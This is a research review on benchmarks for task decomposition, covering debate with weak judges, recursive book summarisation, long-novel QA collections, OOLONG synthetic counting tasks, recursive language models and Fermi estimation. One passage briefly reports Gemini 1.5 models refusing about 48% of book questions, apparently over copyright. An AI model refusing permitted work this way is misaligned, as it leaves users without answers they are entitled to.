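Two experiments from 2026 relied on a difference in ability between debaters and judges rather than on hidden information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-expert judges, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy didn't raise it. The improvement is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 58% is not far above chance and is well below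 the 84% and 88% that human judges reached on hidden stories.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains on QuALITY came from retrieving evidence, and note that Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains in 2024 on several kinds of tasks where the judge could see everything.

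## Questions about full-length books

Reading a full-length book takes more than 12 hours on average (Wu, Ouyang et al., *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021), far longer than reading a QuALITY story. That is too long for one worker under almost any time limit, and chapters are a natural way to divide the reading. Some questions also depend on events that are far apart. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz et al., 2017) gives an example from the script of the film *Jacob's Ladder*. An attacker stabs Jacob with a bayonet early on, and a doctor gives him up for dead at the end. Someone has to connect the two scenes to say which injury killed him.

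### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built a tree that summarises whole books. Its worker was GPT-3, a language model that could process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

1. A program cuts the book into pieces of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks. An average book has about 200 pieces.
2. The model summarises each piece in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many of the preceding summaries as fit, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
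3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. This continues until a single summary of at most 384 tokens remains, usually after four levels of summarising.

People trained the model on individual steps. They first wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and further training steered it towards the kind they preferred. Training began with the opening pieces of each book, moved up to the step that combines them, and included the rest of the tree only later, because the upper steps make little sense until the lower summaries are passable. The raters judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so nobody had to read a book. Writing one summary or making three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes. Reading and summarising a whole book would have taken more than 50 times as long.

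For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for GPT-3's training data. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Surprisingly, training on only the first 10 to 13 pieces of each book, plus the step that combines them, worked as well as training on the whole tree.

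Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the individual steps because errors accumulate from one level of summary to the next. A rater who sees only lower-level summaries can't tell that one of them is wrong. For example, the narrator of the novel *In an Instant* dies in a car crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one of the model's summaries, the crash kills her best friend Mo instead, and Mo later appears at a wedding.

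The experiment is good evidence that a tree can produce something usable from a text about 60 times longer than its workers can read. It is weaker evidence about factored cognition. A program made all the splits, so no worker had to find a decomposition. No model could read the whole book for comparison, so it is also unclear how much of the poor quality came from splitting the book and how much from GPT-3.

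### Asking the question before reading

With 200 pieces of 600 tokens, the final summary keeps about one token in 300. The workers at the bottom must choose what to keep without knowing what questions will be asked. An early detail in a mystery may not seem important until the end. Wu and colleagues also mention love or resentment that builds up through many small signs, each too minor for a chapter summary. Workers also make errors because they see so little of the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, which the model summarized as a marriage proposal.

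Wu and colleagues measured part of this loss with NarrativeQA, Kočiský and colleagues' collection of questions about books and film scripts. A second model answered the questions from the tree's summaries instead of the books. Its answers scored 18.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose to 21.0 with the longer summaries from one level down, and a version of the tree trained only on the opening pieces reached 21.6. The best earlier system, which searched the text for passages relevant to the question, had scored 32.0.

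The alternative is to start from the question. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues added the question to every step of the tree and told the model to answer it from the passage or, if it couldn't, to summarise whatever was relevant. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the result, compared with 10 of 100 for ordinary summaries. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. But adding the question also gives the model 200 opportunities to recall the answer from its training data, and GPT-3 had memorised many of NarrativeQA's answers, so recall may explain some of the improvement.

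Starting from the question also takes more reading, because the question-first tree has to go through the book again for each question, while an ordinary summary can be reused for all of them. NarrativeQA has about 30 questions per story, which would require about 30 readings instead of one.

Even a worker who knows the question can't always tell what is relevant. NoCha, a collection of claims about recent novels, includes one about whether Nusis, a character in the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, can work out what kind of portal a supposed key opens. She can't, because the object is really a cure for a poison. A worker with the chapter in which Nusis examines it can report only that she hasn't succeeded so far. If another worker reports what the object is, the worker at the top can send new questions back to the earlier chapters. Choosing these follow-up questions is the part of factored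 cognition that a fixed summarising tree leaves out, and books are good for testing it.

### Who writes the questions

Kočiský and colleagues gave crowdworkers only Wikipedia plot summaries and asked them to write questions that would test a student who had read the full text. This produced 46,765 questions about 1,567 books and film scripts without anyone having to read the full texts. Because the crowdworkers worked only from summaries, they also couldn't simply reword a sentence of the text as a question. But their questions ask about things that one summariser considered important, which should favour a tree that summarises first.

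NarrativeQA also has problems as an answer key. Wu and colleagues found that a substantial share of its questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied. The human score is only 57 on ROUGE-L, because ROUGE-L compares one person's wording with another's. Those people had read the summaries, and nobody measured how well readers of the full books would do.

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,305 questions about 89 novels. People who already knew the novels, mostly university students of English literature, wrote the questions for about $3,500. Other students who had read the same books answered 90% of a sample of 100 questions correctly in their own words, and 97% when given four options. A fifth of the questions are about how often something happens, such as how many times Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*. These are tedious for one reader, but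 there is an obvious way to decompose them, which is to ask about each chapter and add up the answers. They therefore test careful execution better than they test the ability to find a procedure.

NoCha is probably the best of these collections for decomposition. To build it, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024, *One Thousand and One Pairs*) asked 23 people which recent novels they had read and had them write pairs of nearly identical claims about those novels, one true and one false. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Scoring by pair exposes many answers that are right for the wrong reasons. For example, one model accepted a true claim about hints in a mystery novel, then denied that the hints existed when it judged the false version.

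The 1,001 pairs cover 67 novels with an average of 127,000 tokens. They cost only $3,330, including checks, because the writers had already read the books. At $18 an hour, the lowest rate the project paid, a 12-hour reading would have cost $216 per book, or about $14,500 for all 67. New readers agreed with the key on 148 of 152 single claims (97.4%), which would mean about 95% agreement on pairs if errors are independent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right.

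Karpinska and colleagues also had readers judge how much of the book each of 121 pairs required. They judged that 48% required the whole book, 40% a longer passage, and 12% a sentence or two. Commercial models did worst on the whole-book pairs (42%) and best on the sentence-level pairs (60%). When GPT-4o received only the 50 excerpts that best matched the claim, about a sixth of the book, it got 11 of 15 sentence-level pairs right but only 24 of 58 whole-book pairs. Whole-book pairs are thus harder to solve by simple search, although 15 sentence-level pairs are too few for an exact comparison.

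In *SagaScale*, a newer collection by Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), a language model wrote the questions using Wikipedia's plot summary of each novel and matching excerpts from the text. A second model checked the answers on the web. The collection has 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, most of which are longer than NoCha's. In a sample of 100 questions, five were not fully correct.

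*CLIPPER* (2025) similarly has a model write 19,000 claims from chapter outlines and book summaries, since claims written directly from the full text contained more faults. Training on these claims raised one model's accuracy on a held-out set from 28% to 76%, which is another reason not to measure the floor with a worker who has had no practice.

### Books that models already know

| Collection | Human score | Model with the text | Model without the text |
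|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (ROUGE-L) | 57, from plot summaries | 32, best system before the tree | Just under 32, GPT-3 |
| NovelQA (four options) | 97% | 72%, GPT-4 | 61%, GPT-4 |
| NoCha (pairs) | About 95% | 56%, GPT-4o | 25% expected from guessing |
| SagaScale | – | 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% at most |

On NarrativeQA, GPT-3 did about as well from memory as the best system did with the text. On NovelQA, access to the novel raised GPT-4's score by only 11 points. This gain somewhat understates the value of reading, because GPT-4 could process only 128,000 tokens and Wang and colleagues had to cut off the ends of longer novels. Still, if a tree scored 61% on NovelQA, its workers' reading might have contributed nothing to the score.

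A model can answer questions about a famous novel without having memorised it, because reviews, study guides and plot summaries discuss such novels at length. *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4's knowledge of a book depended on its popularity on the web. Changing the names in a novel doesn't reliably prevent a model from using this knowledge. When Wu and colleagues renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, their model still translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels that had been altered in this way for another test, it identified both the original novels and the changes.

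One remedy is a closed-book test, in which the model gets the question and the book's title but not the text. Du and colleagues tested their questions on four leading models this way and discarded every question any model answered correctly. This was the main reason only 1,124 of 11,584 draft questions were kept. On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7% without the book.

The filter removes questions about the most prominent events and keeps those about details that nobody discusses online. Like any selection of questions that models get wrong, it also raises the share with a wrong answer key. Memory may still help with the questions that remain. A worker who receives chapter 12 of a famous novel may not know the answer but may still know who the characters are and how the story ends, which partly undoes the isolation between workers. An experimenter can check for this by giving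 a worker the question and one irrelevant chapter. If the score is well above the closed-book score, the chapter is helping the worker recall the rest of the book.

Recently published fiction is a better remedy, but only while it is new to the models. Almost all of NoCha's novels came out in 2023 or 2024, so models trained since then may have seen the books or reviews of them. *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* reports that NoCha added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that a previously unseen test may be partly contaminated within months. It compares models whose training data end at different dates, and a book experiment can do the same. If, without the text, models trained after a novel's publication do much better on questions about it than models trained before, the novel is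 no longer new to them.

Copyright makes recent novels difficult to share. Karpinska and colleagues keep the full NoCha set private because of copyright and to stop developers from training on it, so other researchers can't simply rerun the test. They released a small sample about classic novels, which are legal to share but are also the books that models have learned the most about in training. Copyright is also probably why Google's Gemini 1.5 models refused to answer in about 48% of cases. Fiction.liveBench uses stories from a website for amateur writers instead of published novels, but Epoch AI lists only 36 questions for it, too few for most comparisons between a tree and a single worker.

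Newly invented texts avoid both problems but take a lot of work to write. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes a test called CL-Bench, for which experts either invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, or altered existing facts. Without the texts, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Each text took the experts about 20 hours, and a good novel would take longer. An experimenter could instead ask authors for unpublished manuscripts, so that readers would only have to write the questions.

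### When a model can read the whole book

Leading models can now take in a whole novel at once. Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench*, updated in July 2026, tested most of its listed models on inputs of up to a million tokens, and the longest novel in NoCha has 336,000. Experimenters now have to limit how much each worker reads or use a collection of texts too large for any model.

SagaScale gives a rough example of an imposed limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 50.1% when it saw the three 512-token excerpts that best matched the question, 60.6% when it could search up to eight times, and 79.6% with the whole book. If these are the floor, the method under test and the ceiling, repeated search recovered 0.36 of the gap between floor and ceiling. Eight searches return at most about 12,000 tokens, or 5% of an average English novel in the collection. One model saw every excerpt, so this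 wasn't a tree, but a tree would have to beat its score to show an advantage over a single worker who can choose what to read next.

An imposed limit has an advantage over the situation in 2021 because the same model can now serve as the single worker, as every worker in the tree and as the reader of the whole book. Any difference between the tree and the ceiling is then due to dividing the book, an effect that Wu and colleagues couldn't separate from the weakness of GPT-3.

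The limit is also artificial, as it was when experimenters hid the QuALITY stories, so success would mainly show that workers can pass on information. Some questions may leave workers even less to do, because they are difficult only until somebody finds the right chapter. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions about long fiction when it received the right chapter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. With a standard search for relevant passages, each answered only 31. Opus 4.8 had helped to vet the questions, so Gemini's score is the better evidence. A parallel search for the right chapter would be enough for these questions.

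A fair experiment would therefore include a simple baseline, a fixed program that asks the root question of every chapter and gives all the replies to one worker. If the tree does no better than this, its workers' own subquestions have contributed nothing. The experimenter should also vary the token limit per worker, for instance from 2,000 to 10,000 to 50,000. If the tree recovers a similar share of the gap at each limit, it may well do the same for texts that are too long for any model. If it does much worse at the smaller limits, there is little reason to expect similar results on those longer texts.

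Sometimes the limit might even help. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about single stories in short-story collections. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower when it read the entire collection instead of just the relevant story. With a model like that, a tree could beat the supposed ceiling, which would be a clear benefit of splitting. *NovelHopQA* (2025) also found that accuracy fell as the text grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and as questions required more linked steps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally accurate on short and long novels in SagaScale, so this benefit may already be disappearing for single books.

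The other option is to make the collection larger. NoCha's novels total about 8.5 million tokens, more than eight times what most leading models were given in VELC-Bench. However, if a question names its novel, the worker can go straight to that book. For a question about all 67, such as how many are narrated by a murderer, the answer key is easy to assemble from the answers for each book. But the question is also easy to decompose, because it needs only one worker per book and someone to count. A long series with recurring characters would be a harder test, because the fifth volume can change the meaning of an event in the first. Fans who have read every volume could write the questions, though the series with the most fans are also the ones models have learned the most about in training.

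## Synthetic tasks that require reading the whole input

Counting how many of 67 novels have a murderer as narrator requires checking every novel. Researchers can easily build similar tasks by joining thousands of short texts whose properties they already know. Because a program computes the answer, the input can be as long as the experimenter wants. The weakness of these tasks is that there is usually an obvious way to split them.

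### How much of the input a question needs

A long input doesn't by itself make a question hard. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find one phrase or number in a large amount of unrelated text. S-NIAH is a single-needle test from RULER, a 2024 set of synthetic tasks. If the haystack grows tenfold, the answer is still in one sentence. BABILong, from the same year, scatters a few simple facts, such as where a character went and what they picked up, through old novels. The model has to combine these facts, but a longer text doesn't contain more of them.

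Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, classified tasks by how the information they require grows with the input:

| Growth | Example | Needed from 1,000 lines | Needed from 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | S-NIAH: find one number | 1 line | 1 line |
| Linear | OOLONG: count the lines of a certain kind | 1,000 lines | 2,000 lines |
| Quadratic | OOLONG-Pairs: list all pairs that meet a condition | 499,500 pairs | 1,999,000 pairs |

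As the input grew, GPT-5 remained accurate on S-NIAH but got worse on OOLONG, and it failed on OOLONG-Pairs at much shorter lengths. Needle tests like S-NIAH are therefore of little use for testing decomposition. Leading models get nearly all of them right alone, so decomposition can hardly improve accuracy, and the only decomposition they need is a parallel search.

In OOLONG-Pairs, the length of the answer grows quadratically with the input, but the amount of reading grows only linearly. Each line of the input is a question from a numbered user, and a typical task is to list all pairs of users who have both asked about a place or a number. In all 20 tasks, the conditions apply to each user separately, so workers need to classify each line only once, and a program can then list the pairs. In one run shown by Zhang and colleagues, the model's answer had 10,731 pairs, which is the number of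 pairs among 147 users. Finding all pairs of witness statements that contradict each other would be a better test, because no worker can tell from one statement alone whether it belongs on the list.

### How OOLONG is built

The short texts in the synthetic part of OOLONG come from ten datasets, including text messages, headlines and film reviews. Each dataset has 2 to 10 categories. One consists of questions in six categories. "What is the highest waterfall in the United States?" belongs under location, and "How many points make up a perfect fivepin bowling score?" under numeric value. A program can't find all the questions about locations by searching for a word, so something has to read every question.

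For each document, Bertsch and colleagues randomly chose how common each category was, so that a model couldn't guess the answers from the usual proportions. A program then drew texts to match and gave each one a user ID and a date, but left out its category. The documents range from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and each has 25 questions. Some questions ask for the most common category or the number of texts in a category. Others cover only certain users or compare the periods before and after a date.

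To remove wrong labels, Bertsch and colleagues dropped the texts that both of their screening models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, misclassified. Many of these texts clearly had the wrong label, but the filter also removed some that were correctly labeled and just hard to classify. The text messages it removed were almost all genuine messages with sexual content that both models classified as spam.

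Counts get partial credit, equal to 0.75 raised to the power of the error, while answers that name a category, user or date are marked either right or wrong.

### Why nearly perfect workers can get the count wrong

Suppose a document contains 1,000 text messages, 300 of them spam, and each leaf of the tree classifies one message with 98% accuracy. On average, the leaves find 294 of the 300 spam messages and wrongly add 14 of the other 700, for a count of 308. An error of 8 scores 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The count typically varies by four or five in either direction, which sometimes brings it closer to 300, so the average score is about 0.18. That score would make the tree look like a failure even though its leaves are nearly perfect.

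More generally, if a document has N texts, P of which belong to the category, and workers misclassify a fraction e of them, the expected error in the count is e(N − 2P). It is zero if half of the texts belong to the category, because missed texts and wrong additions cancel out. Otherwise it grows with the number of texts. With 2,000 messages and the same share of spam, the expected error is 16, which gives a score of 0.01. To average about 0.74 on the original 1,000 messages, the leaves would have to classify 99.8% of them correctly.

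A worker who checks a sample and finds that 2% of the classifications are wrong can correct the total: (308 − 0.02 × 1,000) / (1 − 0.04) = 300. This removes the predictable part of the error but not the part due to chance. Voting can remove nearly all of the error if workers make independent mistakes, but not if an ambiguous message misleads them all in the same way. The experimenter can also score answers by relative error, which is less than 3% for 308. Questions about which category is more common are less sensitive to misclassification, because 308 spam messages are still far fewer than 692 others.

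Most of the errors single models make on OOLONG come from finding the relevant texts and adding them up, rather than from classifying them. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct category next to each text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. A few lines of code can find and add up the texts perfectly, so classification errors become the main problem in a tree that counts with code.

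Some models also score low because they leave many questions unanswered. On documents of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. On 64% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before answering. If an experimenter measured the floor with one of these models, a tree could appear to recover part of the gap just by returning an answer every time. Telling the single model to attempt every question would make the comparison fairer.

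### Models that write their own decomposition

The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues come closer to a real test of decomposition because the model decides how to split the input. They work as follows:

1. A program stores the whole input as a variable in a Python programming environment. The model initially sees only basic information, such as the length of the input and how it begins.
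2. The model writes code to search the input or print parts of it. It sees only the beginning of a long printout, so it can't simply print everything.
3. The code can send any part of the input to another model call along with a question. It can do this in a loop, for hundreds of parts, and store the replies in variables.
4. The model looks at the results, writes more code if necessary, and eventually returns an answer, which the code may have assembled.

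At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, which answer directly. At greater depths, the models it calls can get their own programming environment and make further calls. Zhang and colleagues used documents of 131,000 tokens for OOLONG and 32,000 for OOLONG-Pairs. The OOLONG-Pairs scores are F1 scores, which fall when the list omits correct pairs or includes wrong ones.

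| Method | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The depth-0 row is the most useful part of the design because it separates the effect of code from the effect of delegation. On OOLONG-Pairs, code alone accounts for about three-quarters of GPT-5's improvement from 0.1 to 58.0. A model without code has to write out thousands of pairs itself. On OOLONG, code alone lowered GPT-5's score by 8 points, and letting it call other models then raised the score by 20. Zhang and colleagues observed that models that couldn't call others fell back on keyword searches, which are a poor way to tell what kind of question each line contains.

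If perfect classification and counting would score 100, the depth-3 system recovered 0.25 of the gap on OOLONG and 0.76 on OOLONG-Pairs. These results may understate what the method can do, because GPT-5 delegated to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The OOLONG test had only 50 questions, probably from just two documents, and each score has a margin of error of up to about 14 points. The differences between depths 1, 2 and 3 on OOLONG are therefore too small to interpret. The steady rise from 58 to 76 on OOLONG-Pairs is more suggestive, but that test had only 20 questions.

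Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. The model often made syntax errors in its code, and at greater depths the models it called had to write code too. The drop is evidence against using Qwen3-Coder as a worker, but not against splitting the task.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the test with two other models and 20 questions per condition. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG alone, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. The documents had at most half as many tokens as those of Zhang and colleagues, and a model that can nearly solve the task alone has little to gain from splitting it. DeepSeek v3.2 went from 0 alone to 42.1 at depth 1, but it had scored 0 only because it wrote long explanations instead of putting the answers it had found into the required format. Some of Kimi K2's failures were also format errors, in which it returned code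 instead of a number.

When one model can already do the task, each extra call only adds a chance of error. On S-NIAH, both models scored 100 alone and between 70 and 90 with recursion. In one case, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text. At depth 2, it instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which are the numbers of protons or neutrons that make a nucleus especially stable.

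### What recursion can do in principle

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a language model that can pause its work, give a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, and continue once it receives the answer. They proved that if each copy can hold S tokens, including its input, the system can solve any problem a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. A model that works alone and periodically summarises its notes to stay within S tokens can solve only problems that need at most about S units of memory, which computer scientists believe is a smaller set.

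One of the proofs converts a long computation into short questions. To find out what a memory cell contains after step 1,000,000, a worker asks what that cell and a few related cells contained after step 999,999, and so on back to the start. The questions stay short because even a very large step number has few digits. However, the chain of questions can be as long as the computation, and unless workers save their answers, they have to work out the same answers repeatedly.

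The theorem is of limited help in choosing tasks because it guarantees that a suitable decomposition exists, but not that workers will find it or carry it out without mistakes. The same is true of Ought's argument that a tree can run any algorithm. The theorem also assumes that each copy can hold the entire input. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten the text a call has to read, so it can't by itself solve a needle test whose haystack is too long for one copy to hold. Recursive language models avoid this limit by storing the input outside the model and reading it in parts.

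Isolated workers may also generalize better to longer problems. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained some models on the full record of each worked solution and others on only the current subproblem. Both did well on problems like those in training, but on solutions only modestly longer, the models given the full record failed while the others remained accurate. A model given the full record can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that always matched the final answer during training.

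### Who supplied the decomposition

In the million-step Towers of Hanoi run of late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the decomposition and the strategy. They call finding good decompositions automatically an open question. In preliminary experiments, they also had models propose decompositions and vote on them. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, but multiplication, like Towers of Hanoi, has a well-known procedure.

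The voting in that run depended on errors being nearly independent, and they were. In two trials on the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded replies over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because confused replies tended to produce errors on the same steps. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

Recursive language models also receive a lot of help. In their instructions to GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues suggested breaking the input into pieces, asking a model about each piece, and combining the answers, which is the right plan for OOLONG. GPT-5 still had to choose the size of the pieces, what to ask about them, and how to combine the replies. Zhang and colleagues also varied the worked examples in the instructions. Examples greatly improved both the model's first attempt to split the task and its final score, even when they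 came from an unrelated task.

LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with linked subproblems, showed a similar effect. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as a recursive language model. Detailed advice on how to list the subproblems, delegate them and check the answers raised this to 65.6%, so part of the difficulty was evidently finding a good way to organise the work. Similar advice lowered GPT-5.2's score to 28.6% when it worked alone, so the advice helped only when the model could delegate. Experimenters should therefore publish their instructions and test the tree with and without hints about how to split the task.

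### When the split is obvious

An OOLONG question can be divided in an obvious way into classifying each text and then counting. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could do this by calling a model once per text, but they reply that such a program would also solve many other tests, including needle tests, where it could check each sentence for the needle. They add that users tend to upload a large document and ask about it without dividing the task themselves, so it is useful to know how well a model performs in that case.

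This is a good defence of OOLONG as a test of single models, but it doesn't help researchers studying decomposition. If a tree does well on the synthetic documents, its workers may only have carried out a plan that any programmer could write quickly. Experiments should at least include a simple program that follows this plan as a comparison, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do. OOLONG is more useful for checking that the basic setup works. A tree that can't count spam messages has a problem with its leaves, its code or its instructions, which would make its failures on harder tasks difficult to interpret.

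Bertsch and colleagues also responded by adding real documents that are harder to split, transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Episodes last four to five hours and average 55,000 tokens, and each input contains 1 to 24 episodes. Fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, which provided the answer key. Typical questions are how many times the players rolled a 20, or which spells more than one character cast.

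Counting events in a conversation is harder than counting separate texts. Players may discuss a spell for many turns before they cast it, mention it again an hour later, or decide afterwards that it never happened. If the transcript is cut into pieces, two workers may count the same spell, or one may count a spell that the players cancel in the next piece. The question includes no rules for what counts as an event or who reports it, so workers have to agree on these themselves. The answer key is also harder to verify than one computed by a program. Several fans checked the records, but Bertsch and colleagues give no error rate. If a recorded count is off by one, a worker with the correct count loses a quarter of the score.

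The show is popular, so models might have learned the answers in training. To test this, Bertsch and colleagues gave three models the episode number and the question but not the transcript. The best run got only 6 of 100 questions right, apparently through lucky guesses.

Early attempts to avoid reading the whole transcript did badly. When GPT-5 could search for relevant lines and run code for up to five steps, it scored 16 points lower on single episodes than when it read the transcript directly. More recently, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested recursive language models on 577 questions about transcripts of roughly 175,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7 alone, 20.6 with code and 33.3 when it could also delegate. The whole gain came from delegation and, with this many questions, is unlikely to be due to chance.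 A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, scored 18.7 alone and 15.1 with delegation.

The recursive Qwen3.8-27B improved further, to 46.6, after training on a mixture of short tasks that included synthetic OOLONG documents but no game transcripts. The training rewarded good results without showing the model how to split the transcripts, so this score is better evidence that a model can find a decomposition than any score on the synthetic documents. Still, Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 54 at this length by reading the transcripts alone, and newer models may do better.

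## Fermi estimation

In a Fermi problem, people estimate a number they can't practically measure or calculate exactly, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog. The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for making good estimates from very little data. Unlike tasks based on books or long lists, a Fermi problem has no text for workers to divide, so they have to think of the parts themselves and supply a number for each.

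The frog question belongs to a set of estimation questions that Ought began compiling in 2019. The species is *Paedophryne amauensis*, which is about 8 mm long. The decomposition divides the frog's volume by the volume of one of its cells. If the frog takes up 40 mm³ and a cell is a cube 0.01 mm wide, each cell has a volume of 0.000001 mm³ and the frog has about 40 million of them. If the cells are 0.02 mm wide, each has eight times the volume and the answer falls to 5 million. Other questions in the set ask how much all the world's beards weigh and how long people could keep breathing if plants stopped making oxygen.

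### Scoring by orders of magnitude

Suppose the frog has 40 million cells. Estimates of 4 million and 400 million are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the second misses by ten times as many cells. Log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true value, is 1 for both. A twofold error in either direction gives a log error of 0.3, and a thousandfold error gives 3.

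Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, turned this into a score between 0 and 1, where A′ is the estimate and A the answer in the key:

fp_score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ |log₁₀(A′/A)|)

An answer scores 1 if it is exact, 0.67 if it is off by a factor of ten, and 0 if it is off by a factor of a thousand or more. The rule comes from science olympiads, which deduct a third of the points for each order of magnitude of error. Olympiads give full points for any answer of the right order of magnitude, but this formula deducts 0.1 even for a twofold error.

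Kalyan and colleagues collected 928 real questions (REALFP) from websites, quizzes and olympiads, and reserved 558 for testing. Each real question came with supporting facts and a short program that calculated the answer from them. They also generated 10,000 simpler questions (SYNTHFP) from 12 templates and a database of about 500 objects. In one template, the question is how many of one object fit into another, and the answer is one volume divided by the other, which ignores the gaps between, say, basketballs in a school bus.

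The trained language model, T5, did badly. Given only the question, it scored at most 0.13 on the real problems, while answering "1,000" every time scored 0.22. A small network trained to predict a number from the question's wording scored 0.32. When T5 also received the right facts, it scored 0.18 by answering directly and 0.36 by writing a calculation for a program to run. Without the facts, its calculations scored at most 0.08, partly because nearly half of them didn't run.

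Later models are much better. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.50 for GPT-4, and Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026) reports an average of 0.61 for an unnamed frontier model in May 2026. An average of 0.61 corresponds to a log error of about 1.2, if errors above 3 count as 3. The model's median score was 0.74, roughly a sixfold error, so some very bad answers pulled the average down.

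This model scored almost the same on questions whose key used one or two steps (0.61) as on those whose key used five or more (0.60). The size of the answer mattered more. The model scored 0.67 when the answer was between 1 and 1,000, 0.53 when it was above a billion and 0.39 when it was below 1. Unclear questions probably also lower the scores. Liu and colleagues had a model separate clear, concise questions from the rest, and all three models they tested did better on the clear, concise ones.

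### When splitting reduces the error

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so errors in the factors add on the log scale. If a worker overestimates one factor by 0.4 on that scale and underestimates another by 0.3, the product is too high by 0.1 on the same scale. The same holds for division, except that an error in the divisor counts with the opposite sign.

Suppose a quantity is the product of k factors, and the estimate of each factor has a log error with standard deviation s. If these errors are independent and have mean zero, their variances add up to ks², so the log error of the product has standard deviation s√k. If the log error of a direct estimate has standard deviation d, splitting the quantity into factors helps only when s√k is less than d, or equivalently when k is less than (d/s)².

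If a direct estimate has an error of 0.8 in log10 units (about a factor of six) and each component estimate has an independent error of 0.4 (a factor of 2.5), multiplying two components gives an error of 0.57, a clear improvement. Multiplying four gives 0.8, which is no better than the direct estimate, even though each component is much easier to estimate than the whole.

Shared bias makes this worse. Suppose the typical error of each factor is still 0.4, but everyone overestimates every factor by 0.2 and the rest of the error is independent. The biases add up to 0.2k, while the combined independent error grows only with the square root of k.

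| Factors (k) | Split, independent errors | Split, shared bias of 0.2 | One direct estimate | Average of k direct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Asking more people about each factor reduces the independent errors but not the bias. But dividing one estimate by another can cancel a bias they share. For example, someone who overestimates the sizes of a frog and its cells by the same factor still gets the right number of cells.

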